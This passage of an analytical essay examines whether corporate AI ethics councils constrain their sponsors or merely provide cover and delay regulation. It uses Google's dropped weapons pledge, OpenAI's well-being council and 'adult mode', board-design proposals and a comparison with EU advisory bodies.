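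Google's old pledges, including the one not to use AI for weapons, were red lines of the kind Metzinger had wanted for Europe. Google replaced them with a judgement about benefits and risks. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that the company would assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". A weapons project could pass that test, whereas the old pledge ruled it out regardless of its benefits. Google now also promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

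Manyika and Hassabis justified an update by arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition and work with companies to support national security. Someone could reasonably conclude from these arguments that Google should help democratic armed forces. But their post didn't mention that the company was dropping its pledges, and when the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the post. Senator Edward Markey objected to the "vague language" in a letter to the company, which his office published. The privacy group EPIC noted in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had made the commitments in response to the outcry over Maven.

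Google asked ATEAC's outside members to help it apply principles that it could rewrite alone. Even a company that followed its council's advice could therefore avoid an inconvenient answer by changing the principles first. Wagner's fourth criterion, a stable list of standards, addresses this weakness. None of this is evidence that Google would have ignored ATEAC, whose members were to serve only for 2019.

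The episode also qualifies Selinger's criticism. If the 2018 principles had been flexible enough to permit anything, Google would have had little reason to delete the passage on weapons and surveillance. The pledges lasted more than six years and probably constrained the company, or at least made some contracts embarrassing. Google drew some bad publicity for dropping them, but nobody could sue it for doing so. As Fortune noted, President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, so American developers had also lost some of their official obligations.

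### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The eight members were researchers and clinicians who study how technology affects mental health, motivation and children's development. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that the company had not chosen a suicide prevention expert. OpenAI selected the members after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a teenager's "suicide coach".

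OpenAI was more explicit than Google had been about who would decide. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," it wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It also said that before the council formally existed, individual members had helped it choose which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose child seemed to be in distress.

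Within hours of that announcement, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says he had not warned his employees. If so, he probably hadn't asked the council either. Altman told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". According to Fortune (2025), he compared the plan to age ratings for films and said the company would still protect younger users and people in a mental health crisis.

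OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

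OpenAI's age-estimation system gave grounds for the worry about minors, since at one stage it wrongly classed about 12% of them as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would expose about 12 million of them to adult content. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

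Overruling the council did not by itself show bad faith. Its members were experts in psychological harm, and OpenAI could legitimately weigh their warnings against adults' freedom to read and write what they like. But the company had asked for advice on healthy interactions with AI, received a unanimous answer on that subject, and had apparently made up its mind beforehand.

In early March OpenAI postponed the feature, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. According to Futurism, it told The Wall Street Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that getting the experience right "will take more time". On 26 March, after a report in the Financial Times, the company confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding,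 according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). As of September, it had neither set a launch date nor cancelled the idea, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Did the advice matter?

OpenAI eventually did roughly what its council had wanted, but many other people were pressing for the same outcome. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the pressures. Engineers struggled to make models produce legal erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees could not see how the product served the company's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It was cutting back on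 side projects too, and closed its video app, Sora, in the same week.

The timing suggests that the council was not the main cause. OpenAI knew the members' view in January and carried on, so something else must have changed its mind by late March. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objections may have been decisive. That is plausible, but the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for those objections, and nobody outside the company can tell which of its reasons mattered most.

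The council may still have had some delayed influence. OpenAI's stated reason for the hold, the need to study emotional attachments, closely resembles its advisers' warning. Their opposition also became public in March, and a headline about a "sexy suicide coach" must have added to the reputational risk that worried investors. If the council did help to stop adult mode, it was probably because someone told a newspaper what the members had said. OpenAI's arrangements for taking advice gave the public no way to learn what the council had advised.

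Raising concerns inside the company may also have been risky. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode, according to TechRadar, which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". The public evidence does not establish which account is right.

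OpenAI did use its council's advice on other products. In May 2026 it launched Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for the company to alert if the adult seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council with informing the work and quotes one member, Munmun De Choudhury, praising the feature. OpenAI accepted its advisers' help in designing safety features but overrode them when they objected to a product. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, had described this pattern seven years earlier in MIT Technology Review's collection. He argued that companies are comfortable with ethics as the daily work of reducing harm, but "terrified" of it as a judgement on whether a product should exist at all.

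The best support here for the claim that councils provide cover is what OpenAI chose to publish. On 27 February, weeks after the unanimous vote, the company released *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which said that on Trusted Contact it was "working closely with experts" from the council. It did not mention that the same experts opposed adult mode, which OpenAI was still preparing to launch. There is a fair case for keeping advice confidential, since members may speak more frankly in private, but a reader of that post would have thought that the company and its advisers agreed.

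## Replies to the critique, evidence for it, and ways to give councils power

Cases like OpenAI's have led some people to distrust anything called ethics. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti named this reaction "ethics bashing", meaning the habit of treating ethics and moral philosophy as trivial because companies misuse them. In a longer version for the special journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she mentions Philip Alston, a human rights expert who joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti thinks companies and their critics both make the error of treating ethics only as a means to an end, since companies value it for improving their reputations and critics dismiss it for achieving nothing else.

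Bietti describes moral philosophy as a way of working out what one believes and why. In her example of surveillance, someone who thinks it stops people from developing their own lives might accept personalised services that open up good opportunities. Someone worried about discrimination would try to reduce biased outcomes, while someone who sees covert watching as a denial of equal respect might want a ban. A vague feeling that surveillance is creepy does not help anyone choose among these policies, but philosophical argument can, because it makes people compare their reactions to particular cases with their general principles and revise either. John Rawls called this process "reflective equilibrium". Nothing in it favours self-regulation, and Bietti thinks it leads to support for effective laws and outside checks.

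Bietti criticizes Paul Nemitz, who asked which problems of AI could safely be left to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratically made rules. She argues that he wrongly separates law from ethics, since people write and interpret laws in the light of moral commitments. She may be right about law in general, but Nemitz's question still matters because a regulator can enforce only the law, whatever moral ideas went into it. Her criticism hardly applies to Wagner, who thought law and ethics could work together, or to Metzinger, who wanted universities to lead the ethical debate.

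Bietti defends ethics, but she uses moral philosophy to attack company ethics boards. She argues that they rarely benefit society because they depend on the company for their funding and mandate. When IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, it was responding to political pressure after the death of George Floyd rather than to its internal ethics process. She also thinks moral inquiry loses much of its worth when a company limits the questions. A board may report that software recognises white people more accurately than Black people, but it should also be free to ask whether the police should use such software at all. A respectable board can also mislead the public into thinking that a disputed policy has become acceptable.

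Bietti's demand for unrestricted inquiry is a good test of a council's independence, but a council can fail it and still be useful. For example, a board that is only allowed to correct the software could still prevent a wrongful arrest. Bietti also doubted that a company's board could push for strong limits. OpenAI's council has since opposed adult mode, which weakens that claim.

### Who gets to define ethics

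In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Ben Green argues that nearly everyone agrees technology should be ethical, so the dispute is over what that requires and who has the authority to decide. He cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, none of them from Africa or South America. The guidelines shared broad principles such as fairness and transparency, but the common wording hid disagreement about how to apply those principles. Green would judge an ethics programme by who defines it and what effects it has.

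Green's article gives an example from outside the councils, the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded this nonprofit coalition in 2016 to develop good practice, and civil society groups joined them. Access Now, one of those groups, resigned in 2020, explaining that it had not found that the partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Green thinks that activists, workers, journalists and scholars acting together have achieved more than ethics programmes aimed at individual engineers.

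Green agrees with Wagner that ethics without enforcement helps companies resist regulation. Green also shares Metzinger's worry about industry setting the terms, but he probably wouldn't be satisfied if professors set them instead, because he objects to excluding the wider public.

In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022), Gijs van Maanen puts part of the blame for ethics washing on ethicists, because academics keep producing lists of abstract principles that companies can adopt without committing themselves to anything in particular. He wants ethicists to start from concrete problems, study the politics around them, and learn from comparable cases.

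Van Maanen's model comes partly from Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American national commission on research involving human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed on what to do in a specific case and disagreed only when they turned to general principles. Van Maanen uses this story to argue for a different kind of ethics, but the commission was an expert ethics body, so the story also counts in favour of such bodies.

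Van Maanen's view fits Wagner's complaint about ethics shopping, which is easier when there are many lists to choose from. He also partly agrees with Metzinger, who thought the HLEG's principles lost their substance in concrete applications. They would probably differ over absolute prohibitions, which leave little room for judging individual cases. Still, a ban on citizen scoring names a specific practice and is much harder to misuse than a promise of fairness. Van Maanen admits that lobbying and research funding may also explain why companies can exploit ethics so easily, but he does not examine them in detail. They may well matter more than how philosophers write.

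### What would count against the critique

A determined critic can interpret almost anything a sponsor does as ethics washing. If the company ignores its council, the critic can say the council was only for show, and if the company follows the advice, the critic can say the council told it what it wanted to hear. Bietti comes close to this when she argues that a board can remain objectionable even if its work has good effects. Her reason is that the board misleads the public, which a survey could at least check.

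To make the charge of ethics washing testable, critics need to say beforehand what they would expect to see if it were true. The best evidence is how a sponsor responds to advice that would cost it money or limit its freedom, since any company may accept advice that suits it.

- A council that constrains its sponsor would sometimes oppose a profitable plan, and the sponsor would change the plan before investors, journalists or courts forced it to.
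- A council that serves as cover might give equally good advice, but the sponsor would go ahead anyway while still mentioning the council in its publicity.
- A co-opted council would seldom object. Its members would take milder positions than they had before joining, and the sponsor would avoid reappointing anyone who caused trouble.
- If a council delayed law, lobbyists or lawmakers would cite it as a reason to wait, and similar bills would tend to advance faster in places without one.

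By these tests, OpenAI's handling of adult mode between January and early March 2026 looks like cover. Its use of the council's advice on Trusted Contact is weak evidence either way, because the company had no obvious reason to resist that feature. Records showing that a council stopped a product its sponsor badly wanted, and gave its advice before any outside pressure, would be strong evidence against the critique. Outsiders often can't look for such a case because the records are secret. Microsoft's AI ethics board, for example, does not disclose the reasons for its decisions, according to Bietti. Secrecy doesn't prove that a board is useless, but it gives outsiders little reason to credit the company for having one.

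A company's vocabulary can't settle the matter either. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo counted words in OpenAI's public texts from December 2015 to July 2025. Some form of "ethics" appeared in only 16 of 424 web articles, and 11 of those used it once. The articles from 2024 contained 687 uses of "safe" and its variants and seven of "ethics". A critic could take this as neglect of ethics, while a defender could reply that OpenAI was not using the word to improve its image. The counts measure language, not conduct, and end three months before OpenAI announced its council.

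### Does voluntary action weaken support for law?

The best experimental evidence for the delay claim comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether companies can prevent strict rules by adopting modest ones themselves. Voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, especially when every company in the industry joined.

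In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) explains that the researchers first asked people about strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary effort and asked again. Depending on the version, either all or half of the companies took part, and they promised packaging with either 70% or 30% recycled content.

The team also simulated political outcomes. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made the shallow commitment, and 4% when it made the deeper one. Industry-wide participation therefore mattered more than the depth of the commitment, and Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work. The percentages are shares of simulated contests, not of people who changed their minds, so fairly small shifts in opinion could have produced them.

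If the same holds for AI, a council at one company should barely weaken support for law, but guidelines backed by the whole industry could weaken it considerably. That would make the HLEG a more plausible cause of delay than ATEAC. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants heard about a definite change to a product, while an ethics council offers only advice. They also answered a survey without the lobbying and news coverage that surround a real bill.

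Distrust of AI companies might weaken the effect further, since people who are suspicious of the industry may not find its councils very reassuring. In Verasight's poll *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents said AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that American voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

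No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether voluntary action by AI companies lowers support for AI law. Among the closest studies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged packages of rules whose features varied. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or warfare, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. The experiment did not test how people would react if companies acted first.

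*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closer to testing the mechanism. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation. So reassurance can reduce the demand for rules, though the messages described the technology's effects, not companies' self-restraint. AIPI also found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when its pollsters offered standards as an alternative. That resembles the packaging result, but some people may have preferred a milder option.

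A council might also weaken support for regulation indirectly, by increasing trust in its company. In most of the statistical models in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support. Both studies are correlational, and neither shows that an ethics council raises trust.

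### What binding powers would cost

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants its board to reduce risk: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

A board's *responsibilities* could include advising the company's directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, interpreting ethics principles, or receiving whistleblower reports. Schuett and colleagues consider release decisions among the most important points at which to intervene. Google created ATEAC to advise on hard cases such as facial recognition but gave it no say over releases.

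A board's *legal structure* involves a trade-off between access to information and independence. An internal board can more easily learn what the company is doing, but senior managers can disband it. An external board can hold the company to a contract, though it may take longer to understand the business. Meta, which owns Facebook, funds its Oversight Board through a trust. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members.

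For *membership*, the paper suggests that a formation committee will often be the best way to choose the first members, and that the board would be more independent if it chose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and members should never lose their seats over the substance of a decision. Such rules might have prevented ATEAC's collapse, either by producing a less divisive group of members or by making it harder for Google to end the council.

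A board's *decision-making* rules can also weaken it. A board that cannot call its own meetings may be unable to respond to an emergency, and a very high voting threshold biases it towards doing nothing. *Resources* affect a board's competence and independence. Axon, which makes police equipment, paid each member of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board had two official meetings a year. That may be enough for general advice, but it is hardly enough for checking a complex AI model before release.

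A company can make an external ethics board's decisions binding by contract. The board still cannot physically stop a launch, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse because they would be giving up control over their own products. The law may also limit how much power a company can transfer. As a compromise, the contract could let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board.

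Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they found with binding powers, and these cover content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Bietti objects that the board leaves Meta free to design the algorithms that choose what users see, draws attention away from those algorithms, and helps protect the company from outside regulation. If she is right, a veto over a narrow question can protect a company better than advice on a broad one, because the company can point to cases it lost.

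Boards without a veto can still publish their advice or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations drew attention to the plan but also left Axon free to choose new advisers. Later that year, the company announced a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

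Stronger boards would answer the claim that councils only provide cover, but could make the claim that they delay regulation more plausible. In the packaging simulations, supporters of regulation did worst when the whole industry made a serious commitment. If every leading AI company gave an outside board a veto over releases, lawmakers might see less need to act. That would be reasonable if the boards worked well, but a major mistake if companies could later withdraw the boards' powers.

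### The European Group on Ethics in 2026

The EGE, the public advisory body that supplied the phrase "ethics shopping" in 2018, has no binding powers. The European Commission appoints its members, but they can choose subjects themselves as well as respond to requests for advice, so the Commission does not fully control their agenda.

On 16 November 2026 the EGE and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint Ethics Advice Mechanism statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that traditional safeguards are no longer enough, and urged the EU to enforce the AI Act and avoid weakening existing legislation. They said lower-risk uses of AI could advance more quickly, but high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse systems would need stronger testing and human oversight. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that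 develop it, and to learn from incidents and near misses.

This advice counts against a general version of the delay claim, because an ethics body was asking for law to be enforced and kept up to date. The advice is also in tension with the Commission's own proposal, a year earlier, to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. An advisory group can evidently publish a position that its sponsor may not welcome.

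The Commission seems to have no duty to answer. The Ethics Advice Mechanism describes a five-step process, from the initial request to "delivery and impact", that does not include a formal reply from the Commission. In early December 2026 it was too soon to judge whether the statement had changed policy. A duty to publish its reasons for rejecting advice would constrain the Commission much less than a veto, and would let outsiders see when it had overruled its advisers.

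| | HLEG | ATEAC | OpenAI's council | EGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Commission chose the members | Google chose the members and published no criteria | OpenAI chose the members | Commission appoints the members |
| Published mandate | Write ethics guidelines, then advise on policy and investment | Advise on hard cases under Google's AI Principles during 2019 | Advise on well-being and healthy interactions with AI | Advise the Commission, on request or on its own initiative |
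| Publication of advice | Yes, both main documents | Google planned a summary report, but the council never met | No regular publication; its opposition to adult mode emerged through the press | Yes |
| Duty to respond | None known | None announced | None announced; OpenAI kept responsibility for decisions | None in the published outline of the process |
| Power to block | None | None | None | None |
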